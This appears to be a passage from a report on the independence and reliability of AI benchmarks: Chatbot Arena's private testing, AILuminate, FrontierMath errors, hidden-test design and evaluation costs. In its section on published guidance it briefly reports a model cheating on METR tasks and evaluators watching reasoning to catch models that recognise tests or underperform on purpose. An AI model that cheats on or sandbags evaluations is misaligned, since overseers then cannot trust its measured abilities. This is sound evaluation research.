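Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their figures are much less reliable. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena pointed out that the result depends on the researchers' own assumption about how much the versions would vary.

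The effect of luck on a model's score also shrinks after release, because Arena keeps collecting votes and the earlier selection doesn't affect the new ones. If a model is released with 2,000 private votes and a score that is 11 points too high by luck, another 2,000 votes should roughly halve the excess. But under the rules at the time, a new model could appear on the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. Its score on release day, when the most people were looking, could therefore include the luck that got it selected.

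Some of the gain reflects real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so visitors probably preferred the higher-scoring version. Arena thinks it is good if private testing helps a company find its best model.

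Arena's argument holds for someone choosing between released models, provided that the released model is the one that received the score. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it is. The leaderboard is less reliable for judging which company builds better models, because a company whose models are weaker on average can rank higher if it gets 27 attempts and its rival gets one. The version that visitors like best may also lead because of a writing style that does not help with other work.

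In its first response, Arena said it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison criticised this response, saying that companies could still use the scores to choose which model to release, and that hiding the other scores deprived everyone else of useful information.

### Who receives the prompts

Companies that serve their own models through an API receive every prompt that Arena's visitors send to those models. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers could ask Arena for at most 20% of the data from its model's contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%.

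Private versions increase the share of prompts a company collects, because each added version brings more contests. When the researchers went from one version to three, their share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that its published policy explains this.

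One of the disputed numbers depends on which models count as open. Arena said the paper put open models' share of the leaderboard's contests at only 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers publish more than the weights. Adding the models with downloadable weights brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

To test whether Arena data helped, the researchers trained versions of a model on mixtures with different shares of it, keeping the total amount of training fixed. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Scores on other tasks barely improved. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge, so the result does not directly measure human voters' preferences. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because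 its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. The experiment suggests that training on Arena data probably raises a model's score on Arena, but does not show by how many points.

### Why new questions did not prevent this

New prompts stop a developer from memorising answers, but none of the advantages that Singh and colleagues describe depend on memorisation. A company with 27 scores can pick the best one to publish even if no prompt is repeated.

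The new prompts also come from much the same people as the old ones, who ask about similar things and like similar replies. A company that has received a fifth of all past prompts can train a model on what these visitors tend to ask, and it can learn from repeated private tests which replies they tend to prefer. Even though the prompts are new, the company knows the population they come from far better than its rivals do.

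Arena replied that it would state explicitly that every company may test several versions, and would mark the models it had retired. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

This label addresses luck only for companies that test more than ten versions. For a company that tests exactly ten, luck would still add about 17 points on average, at the precision of the Aya-Vision-8B experiment. The changes do not require Arena to publish the discarded scores. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing any score, a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time, and equal treatment when Arena retires models or decides how often to show them.

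### AILuminate and its industry owners

MLCommons, which owns the safety test AILuminate, spreads control among many organisations. It is a nonprofit with the US tax status used by trade associations, and had more than 125 members in 2024, including technology companies and academics, according to AIwire (2024). Its board balances members from universities, small companies and large companies. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that an open working group designed the test and decided by consensus on matters such as which hazards to include. Employees of Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere were among those who wrote the paper. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, lists Google as his affiliation.

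The AILuminate test has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided between 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test (MLCommons' *Technical Users*). The prompts are designed to draw out dangerous or illegal replies in 12 categories, and each model receives one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". When the test launched, none of the models had been given information about the prompts in advance, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*.

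Developers can practise offline or online. The offline practice test uses the public prompts and open-source grading software. The online version uses the official test's private grading system, in which a group of language models grades the replies. This makes practice more realistic, but it also allows adaptive reuse, even if the prompts are hidden. A developer that practises online often enough could learn which kinds of reply pass and train its model to write them.

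MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* bar developers from practising many times and advertising their best score. A company may cite only official results that MLCommons has published, and must give the version, the language and the date it looked them up. It may not publish practice results, and must describe them as unofficial even in internal messages.

The same guidelines also restrict critics. If an outside researcher ran the practice prompts and found that a highly graded model often gave dangerous replies, publishing that result would break the guidelines. They also forbid comparing AILuminate grades with results from other tests. If the guidelines made an exception for independent research clearly labelled as unofficial, they would still prevent most misleading advertising without silencing criticism.

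For tests still in development, MLCommons mainly evaluates models with downloadable weights and removes their names from the report. This is reasonable while the method may still be wrong, but readers cannot tell which companies' models did badly.

A consortium protects against the problem at FrontierMath better than a single sponsor, because rivals have good reason to object if one member gets the questions. They have less reason to object to a test that is too easy for all of them, since every member that sells a chatbot benefits if most chatbots get respectable grades. University members on the board help with this, and a published list of who can read the private prompts would too. ImageNet's organisers did not face the problem in this form because they had no product in the contest. NIST, a government body, does not sell models either.

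### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI, which made GSM1k and runs the private SEAL leaderboards, now ranks the models of a company that owns almost half of it. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest about $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale's staff may guard the hidden questions as carefully as before.

Meta's stake gives Scale a reason to avoid embarrassing its largest investor, and it gives Meta's rivals a reason not to send Scale their unreleased models. It does not show that Meta has seen any questions or influenced any scores. Scale could have another organisation test Meta's models, or at least flag those models on the leaderboard.

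Scale had a conflict of interest even before the deal, because it sells training data to AI developers. If the same company writes both a hidden test and its customers' training material, the two may resemble each other even if no test questions leak. A customer's model could then do well on SEAL partly because it trained on similar questions, written by the same people to similar instructions.

### Rules for an independent test

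The simplest remedy is to publish the contract, or at least its main terms, before anyone sees a score. For FrontierMath, one sentence stating that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions would have helped readers interpret o3's 25% score. Contributors need the same information before they start work, because some might refuse to write questions that a company could use to prepare its models.

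Disclosing a sponsor's role does not give other developers equal access to the test. An evaluator can give every developer the same practice questions, as ImageNet and AILuminate do. If a sponsor insists on owning a set of questions, the evaluator can exclude those questions from the public ranking and use only ones it has withheld from every company. Sponsorship affected so much of FrontierMath that this would have left only the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems.

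To counter selective publication, evaluators should list each test in a public register before running it. An entry would identify the model version, the set-up, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. If Arena had listed all 27 of Meta's versions under code names, readers would have known that the released model was one of 27. They could then have taken about 20 points off its first score, even if Arena had kept the other 26 scores confidential. Arena could have published those scores some months later, when they no longer revealed anything about unreleased products.

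Registration also limits the evaluator. If the entry fixes the scoring rule in advance, the evaluator cannot change it after seeing which company would benefit.

A developer has legitimate reasons to read a report before publication. The evaluator may have used the wrong settings, or described a security weakness that the developer needs time to fix. But the developer could also use this review to delay the report indefinitely. A short deadline would prevent this, especially if the evaluator then published the report with the developer's objections attached.

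Even without a formal veto, a developer has influence over an evaluator that wants to test its next model. OpenAI gave Epoch access to GPT-5.4 before its release and could decline to do so for a later model. An evaluator that relies on early access may hesitate to publish a harsh result. It has less reason to hesitate if it can also test the released model as an ordinary customer, or if several organisations receive early access on the same terms.

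A third party needs to decide appeals and sanctions. ImageNet's organisers investigated Baidu and also chose its penalty. Cohere's researchers and Arena discussed their dispute privately, then argued it in a paper and a blog post, with no third party to rule on the facts. People could penalise Epoch for failing to tell its contributors about OpenAI's involvement only by trusting it less. A small panel with no financial link to any ranked company could hear such disputes, but it would need access to the evaluator's records of every run.

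### What the published guidance covers

OpenAI published its advice on outside testing, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, in May 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, issued its own best-practice document in July. The two documents overlap on much of the technical method, but neither covers money or ownership.

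| Subject | OpenAI, May 2026 | International Network, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Prefer private or newly written tasks | Keep questions, answers or both private |
| Set-up | Strongest credible set-up to measure capability, fixed set-ups to compare models | Same scoring for all models, while prompts may vary with the purpose |
| Records | Report the set-up, budget and checks for errors | Keep full logs of the test and the grading |
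| Registration | Not covered | Best practice, according to the glossary |
| Funding and ownership | Not covered | Not covered |
| Developer's right to review or block | Not covered | Not covered |

OpenAI's main concern is that a poor set-up will make a model look weaker than it is. It cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text it processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores can also be too high. When METR, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had cheated on some of them, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

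These examples show that an evaluator who has hidden the questions can still double or halve the result by setting the budget or deciding which successes count as cheating. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding software. It has a sound technical reason, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest, but the request also lets the company being tested choose part of the test.

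In return, OpenAI offers evaluators more information. METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, have been able to read its models' reasoning since GPT-5. That helps them detect when a model recognises a test or deliberately does badly. OpenAI decides who gets this access, and its guidance does not cover what happens if an evaluator publishes something the company dislikes.

The International Network's document covers registration in more detail, though only in its list of definitions. It defines preregistration as agreeing on the approach and objectives before collecting any data. For AI tests, this includes reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before the evaluator starts working on the model. The document does not suggest a public register, so an evaluator could follow this advice and still keep the plan and any unpublished results private.

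The Network also recommends checking early results against the developer's own scores, because a large difference may mean that the model is running badly. This is a useful way to find faults, but it could weaken an evaluator's independence if done carelessly. An evaluator that investigates only when its score is lower than the developer's will correct the errors that hurt the developer and miss those that help it. It should examine scores that seem too high, or too close to the developer's, just as carefully.

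The Network's document does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results, which partly explains why it does not address ownership. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* covers reporting in more detail. It recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and the uncertainty in the result. A report could meet these conditions without identifying who paid for it.

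### What the law requires

None of this guidance is binding. The United States has no federal law that requires developers to face questions they have not seen.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers can do much of this themselves, with questions they wrote, and the Act does not require anyone to withhold the questions from them.

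Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the International Network, the code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must not come from a fault in the test, must hold outside the test, and must be the same when somebody repeats it. A developer that trained on the answers would fail the first condition, but one that kept its own test questions out of the training data could meet all three even if no outside evaluator held the test.

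The Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API. The Act leaves the Commission to decide whether to use hidden questions.

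## Finding errors in a test that outsiders cannot read

Anyone can check the answers to a public test and report mistakes. Only people the evaluator chooses can read a withheld test, so its wrong answers may go unnoticed for a long time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 5% of FrontierMath problems contained an error, but in 2026 it found errors in 42% of them.

Withheld answers also make it harder to check the scoring. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) describes an entrant's attempt to do so for the FinReason Cup, a contest on financial data. For one of the contest's rules, the correct answer seems always to be the reported figure with its sign reversed, which requires no arithmetic. This was true of all 110 such cases in the practice set, whose answers are public. The entrant had to assume that it was also true of the 162 cases in the ranked set, because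 the organisers have not published those answers.

### How often the official answers are wrong

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) distinguishes three reasons a model may lose a mark. The model may be wrong. The grader may reject a correct answer, for example one that writes a formula in an equivalent form. Or the test may be faulty, with a wrong official solution, contradictory conditions or a missing assumption. Telling these apart requires the question, the official answer and the model's reply.

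Error rates also depend on what the checkers count as an error. ImageNet's organisers found wrong labels on 0.3% of the 1,500 test images they checked. A label can also be ambiguous without being wrong, as when a photograph shows two kinds of fruit. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) puts ImageNet's error rate at roughly one in 20, similar to its estimate for the FrontierMath benchmark. The higher figure may reflect a broader definition of an error, a different set of images, or both.

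A dispute over Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions in many subjects, partly concerned the same issue. Phan, Gatti and colleagues released 2,500 questions and kept others private (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, had people and AI software compare the public chemistry and biology answers with published research. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

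Phan and colleagues then ran their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the number of experts needed to flag a question.

The organisers' selection method probably made errors more common. They accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and reviewers did not have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps the remaining 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty questions if no model happens to give one of the wrong official answers. The error rate then rises from 5% to 21%.

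FutureHouse could check the public questions without permission, but not the private ones. The private questions may have similar faults if the organisers chose them in the same way.

### FrontierMath's errors

The 2024 estimate for FrontierMath came from second reviews of a random sample of problems. In May 2026 Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them all thoroughly. It released a corrected version a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that it corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five, and corrected 12 of the 50 in Tier 4 and removed seven.

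Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 5% and 42%. If 42% of problems had errors, reviewers who caught every error in a random sample of 20 problems would find at most one flawed problem only about three times in 10,000. The two figures do not cover exactly the same problems, because Epoch added more after the first estimate. But the early reviewers probably also missed many errors. Someone who reads the author's solution can overlook a mistake that solving the problem independently would reveal.

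The errors made models look weaker than they were. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about half of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 of the old version. If every error caused the scoring program to reject a correct answer, even a perfect model could have scored only about 57%. The ceiling was probably somewhat higher, because some errors may not have changed the answer. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch reported that all models scored higher but their rankings were similar.

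*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote a test of 100 research-level questions, mostly during a three-day workshop. Unlike FrontierMath's contributors, they could all see every question and the models' answers, and their discussions led to several corrections, some of them major.

They still missed some mistakes. After the workshop, a review by language models flagged 16 possible problems. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed three. Later test runs led them to correct four more answers, three of them to the answers GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

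AI review could help evaluators check hidden tests without publishing them, but running a model on its developer's servers carries the same risk of a leak as having it grade answers there. The review may also find mostly errors that lowered scores and miss those that raised them, because an author has a reason to recheck a question when a strong model disagrees with the official answer, but not when the model repeats the author's mistake.

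### How a 5% error rate can reverse a ranking

If a test has 500 questions and 25 of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%.

Two weaker models might do as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 475 sound questions | 437 | 427 |
| Correct on the 25 faulty questions | 23 | 10 |
| Gives the wrong official answer on the faulty questions | 0 | 15 |
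| True score | 460 (92.0%) | 437 (87.4%) |
| Reported score | 437 (87.4%) | 442 (88.4%) |

Model A is better on both kinds of question, but Model B ranks higher because it repeats 15 of the test's mistakes. Model B might share a common misconception with the people who wrote the test, or it might have trained on an unreliable source they used or on the official answers.

In general, let e be the share of faulty questions, p a model's accuracy on the sound ones, and m the share of faulty questions on which it gives the wrong official answer. Then

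reported score = (1 − e)p + em

With an error rate of 5%, the weaker model ranks higher if its m exceeds the stronger model's by more than 19 times their gap in p. Here the gap in p is about 2.1 percentage points, so the difference in m has to exceed about 40 points, and it is 60 points.

If both models almost never match a wrong official answer, the errors lower their scores by the same proportion and their order stays the same. This may be why FrontierMath's rankings changed little. Its problems were designed to give a model less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer, and a model would rarely match an author's wrong answer by luck. Errors are more likely to change the rankings on multiple-choice tests, because there are only a few wrong answers to pick from.

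### Secret tests that measure the wrong thing

A test can have perfect answers and still be a poor measure of the ability its users care about. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They started with 46,114 papers and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose the final 445 and answered a standard set of questions about each.

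Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions were open to dispute, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence that the test measured what it claimed to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The experts' reviews also involved judgement, and two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

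One example is AIME, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can handle large numbers. A secret test made of new questions in the same style would have the same fault.

The required answer format can also distort a score. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. FrontierMath requires a Python function that returns the answer within 30 seconds, so a model that solves the problem but writes a slow function gets no credit. Outsiders can spot this possible weakness because Epoch publishes its instructions to models, though it hides nearly all the problems.

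### Private questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues want evaluators to publish this kind of information routinely. They propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, the official answers, the rule for deciding whether a reply matches an answer, and the method of combining the results into a score. The design is the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

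They compare five tests to show how this could work. One is HELM, a set of language-model tests from Stanford that publishes nearly everything, including the models' replies.

| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Private | Public, with detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades |
| NIST's face recognition test | Private | Partly public, with protocols and detailed reports but little about specific tasks |
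| Scale AI's SEAL | Private | Partly public, with broad subjects and general methods |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from users, with a public scoring formula | Partly public, with open records and a documented ranking method |
| HELM | Public, apart from some medical data | Public, with 42 scenarios and seven kinds of measure |

The SAT comes closest to their ideal. Outsiders cannot read the current questions, but they can check whether students with higher scores do better at university, and whether this holds for different groups. They describe no comparable evidence for SEAL, and readers have another reason to doubt it because Scale AI, which runs SEAL, also sells training data. HELM is easy to inspect, but developers can train on it.

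Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST's test as high but the openness of its design as only moderate, and they attribute the trust largely to NIST's neutrality. The comparison therefore does not show that a public design is what makes people trust a test. The ratings are also Truong and colleagues' own judgements, as they did not survey the people who use the tests.

They do not make clear how much of the scoring method they would hide. They count the scoring rule as content, but elsewhere they say scoring criteria should be public. They also argue that Arena's public formula encourages companies to tune their models to it. But a hidden scoring rule makes grading errors much harder to find. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends publishing the formula or code for a measure, and the prompt if a language model does the grading. Publishing seems the better default,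 because a developer learns much less from the rule than from the questions.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical way to publish a test's design. It provides a form with 27 questions about who made the test, what it measures, where its data came from, how the scoring works and what evidence supports it. An evaluator could complete most of the form without revealing any test questions.

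Publishing FrontierMath's design would not have exposed its errors, which were in individual problems and answers. Truong and colleagues also describe the case for full openness, whose supporters would publish everything and deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions. That would expose more errors but protect each new question only briefly.

### Why uncertainty could discourage gaming

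Truong and colleagues also use economic theory to argue for private content. They treat testing as a game in which the evaluator sets the test first and the developer then decides how to work on its model. The developer can game the test by making changes that raise the score without improving the model in the way the evaluator wants. This is harder if the developer does not know exactly what will earn a high score.

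In one model they cite, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), an evaluator chooses at random between two ways of weighting the results. Suppose a developer has ten weeks, and each week adds 3 points to its AI model's coding score or 2 points to its mathematics score. If the developer knows that only coding will count, it will spend all ten weeks on coding.

Now suppose the evaluator will toss a coin after the work is finished to decide which score counts. Ten weeks of coding would earn either 30 points or nothing, an average of 15. Four weeks of coding and six of mathematics would earn 12 points either way. A cautious developer may prefer the certain 12 points and improve both skills, but one that cares only about the average will still spend all its time on coding.

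Ederer, Holden and Meyer therefore have to assume that the developer dislikes risk. They also assume that it knows more than the evaluator about which skills it can improve most easily. The first assumption may not hold for AI companies. A start-up that would attract a lot of investment by coming first, and lose little by coming tenth, has good reason to take risks.

Braverman and Garg (2020) study people who spend effort or money changing their characteristics to get a better result from an automated classifier. They show that the best balance between accuracy and this spending requires some randomness. Truong and colleagues compare this to a hidden test set that keeps changing, where the same model might get a different score each time. The comparison is weaker for a fixed hidden test set, because repeated submissions gradually reveal what earns a high score.

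An evaluator can also create uncertainty by leaving a rule undecided. For example, it might announce that models will receive letter grades on a safety test before deciding what score earns an A. If it set the threshold in secret instead, developers would have something definite to guess. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) show that leaving some terms of a contract open can be best when other parts of a person's performance cannot be verified.

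Other models show that secrecy can do harm. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that hiding a classifier can make it less accurate, particularly if its designer does not know what people believe about it. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) found that when people share what they have learned about a hidden rule within their own group, some groups can end up with much better chances to improve than others. A large company with many past scores could have a similar advantage over a newcomer.

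The argument also depends on whether developers respond to a test by gaming it or by improving their models. If a safety test shows that their models give dangerous advice about medicines, developers should know so they can fix it. Publishing the subject while hiding the questions allows both responses. None of this theory is direct evidence about how AI developers behave, and Truong and colleagues apply most of it by analogy.

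### Ways to check a hidden test

The simplest check is to publish a sample. Epoch has released 12 FrontierMath problems, ten from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4. Readers can judge their style and difficulty, but 12 problems are too few to estimate the error rate well. If 5% of a test's questions are faulty, a random sample of 12 has a 54% chance of containing no faulty ones. A sample needs 59 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample must also be random, since an evaluator would prefer to show its best questions.

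A larger sample gives developers more material to imitate, so Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada concludes that evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of a test. Evaluators have not agreed how large it should be.

Evaluators can publish all the questions once they retire a test. Outsiders can then check every answer, and the evaluators can recalculate the old scores. If the same people wrote the next test in the same way, the errors in the old one also give a rough idea of how many errors to expect in the new one. But the corrections come after buyers and researchers have relied on the scores.

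A confidential audit can find errors while the test is still in use. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests sharing sensitive material with trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers. The auditor should choose questions at random from the whole test, including those that every model got right. Specialists should solve them before seeing the official answers, and the auditor should decide in advance how many must disagree with an official answer before the question counts as faulty. Each reader adds some risk of a leak, and there may be few suitable specialists who did not help write the test.

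Besiroglu and colleagues also planned to pay people more for reporting errors in FrontierMath. This works less well for a hidden test than for a public one, because only people with access to the problems can look for mistakes.

Some mathematics tests need no answer key. Epoch AI has built one from 68 conjectures written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The computer checks each proof directly, so a wrong official answer cannot lower a model's score. The statement of a problem can still be wrong, and a model might then prove something easier than intended. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written 50 of the statements in Lean. Epoch directed AI to write the other 18 and warned that they might contain errors. This method works only for tasks whose results a computer can verify.

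A cryptographic hash can show whether an evaluator has changed a test, for instance to help a sponsor's model. Before the first run, the evaluator publishes a hash of the file containing the questions, answers and scoring code. An auditor who later receives the file can calculate the hash again. If it matches the published hash, the evaluator has not changed the file. If the evaluator publishes a separate hash for each question, it can reveal one question without exposing the rest. Each file should also include a long random string, or someone who knows a question could find its answer by hashing likely guesses.

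A matching fingerprint does not show that any answer is correct. Correcting an error also changes the fingerprint, so the evaluator needs to publish a new one with a record of what it changed and why. Epoch's change log gives the number of problems it corrected and removed. Fingerprints of the old and new versions would let an auditor confirm those numbers.

Evaluators can also report how uncertain a score is. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in the official answers.

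If an auditor had found five of those 100 answers to be wrong, the model's true score on the same questions could be from 78% to 88%, depending on how it answered the five. Five errors in 100 randomly chosen questions from a much larger test would be consistent with an error rate of about 2% to 11% in the whole test. The evaluator should report this range alongside the confidence interval, because testing a model on more questions would narrow the interval without correcting any answers.

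## What withheld tests cost

Scoring cost ImageNet's organisers very little, because each team ran its own program and uploaded only a text file of guesses. Their main expense was collecting and labelling the photographs, and they used one test set for six contests. An evaluator that withholds the questions as well as the answers has to run each model itself or pay for access to it, and may need new questions within a year.

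Developers charge for API access by the token. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 and $0.40. For a task that uses a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, the evaluator pays $22.50 with Opus and $0.14 with Flash.

### Writing the questions

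Hard questions are expensive because specialists have to write them. Epoch AI's job adverts for FrontierMath offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, and $200,000 a year for a project lead on a contract of about seven months, according to flying buttress, a user of the forum LessWrong. The user roughly estimated that the whole project would cost $400,000 to $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems. Tiers 1–3 ended up with 300, so the problem writers' fees at the advertised rates would have been between $90,000 and $300,000.

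Tier 4 cost far more per problem. Authors earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, according to Scientific American. At that rate, 50 problems would cost $375,000. Epoch AI also offered travel money to several dozen mathematicians for a two-day meeting to finish the set. Paying only for problems that a current model cannot solve makes a test more expensive as models improve, because authors have to discard more attempts.

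Humanity's Last Exam offered question writers prizes instead of fees. Scale Labs lists $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but at least 1,950 of them won no money, and their writers could expect only to be named as co-authors. Epoch AI puts the number of contributors at nearly 1,000. A less prominent test could not count on so much unpaid work.

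### Human baselines

A model's score is easier to interpret if people have taken the same test. For *ARC-AGI-2*, 407 people attended 515 sessions of 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 per session and $5 for each task they solved, so the session fees alone came to between $59,000 and $77,000. Many of the tasks they tried were left out of the final test, so some of this money went toward selecting tasks.

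ARC Prize tested people on its next set of puzzles in smaller groups, three days a week, at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the fee as $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game solved, and *VISTA* (2026) puts the number of participants at 486. If each came once, the session fees totalled between $56,000 and $68,000. Participants completed about nine games per session, so bonuses could have added as much as $22,000 to the cost, which also included rent and staff.

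Expert baselines can be cheap if the experts enjoy the work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered mathematicians $150 for four and a half hours, about $33 an hour, and a share of $10,000 in prizes. Baselines for long tasks take much more of people's time. Hugging Face mentions 71 expert attempts at RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. With a limit of eight hours each, the attempts could have taken up to 568 hours in total.

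### Running the models

The cost of a run depends mainly on how much work the model has to do. The table gives some of Hugging Face's figures for testing one model or agent once. Most of these tests are public, but a withheld test of the same kind would cost about as much to run.

| Test | What the model does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Answers questions in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 in API fees |
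| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 programming faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Carries out web-assistance tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 Kaggle competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The PaperBench figure includes more than $1,300 for another model to grade the results. OpenAI made a smaller version, PaperBench Code-Dev, because many groups could not afford the full test. Code-Dev costs about $4,200, but it assesses the code without running it, so it cannot show whether the model has reproduced a paper's results.

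The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project, tested nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. That paid for 21,730 attempts at tasks, at about $1.84 each. Each combination of model and benchmark was run only once, and eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent. On τ-bench, a customer service test, Hugging Face reports that performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed on the same task eight times.

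Spending more on a test run does not guarantee a higher score. Princeton University's *HAL* lists an agent that scored 40.0% on a web-browsing test for $1,577. Another agent, with a different model and different surrounding software, scored 42.3% for $171.

ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run is about $83 for each of the 120 semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2. Entrants in its Kaggle contest could spend $50 on computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to *ARC Prize leaderboard shows cost still matters*. The Decoder reports that for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize planned to save money by allowing agents at most five times as many attempts as people.

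The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The median cost per solution was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The two models completed 23 runs between them, which would have cost about $6,700 in total if each run had cost the median for its model.

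In earlier cyber tests with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, AISI paid an average of about $10 per run and less than $60 for any single run. It found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If one doubling raises a model's success rate from 40% to 50%, two more would raise it to about 70%, at eight times the original limit.

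### Spending less on each run

Many questions in a fixed test have little effect on how models rank. Hugging Face cites research that cut the computing needed to run HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order. The best comparable method for testing agents, which keeps only tasks of medium difficulty, cuts computing by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Both methods use earlier results to identify the useful items, and a new hidden test has no earlier results.

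AISI's free software optstop works without earlier results. It stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that this saved 57% to 97% of planned attempts in trials on public tests. The software requires more data when the success rate appears to be below 1%, because a single success may be what matters in a test of dangerous abilities. An evaluator that had planned only a few attempts per task would save less.

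### Security, staff and replacement

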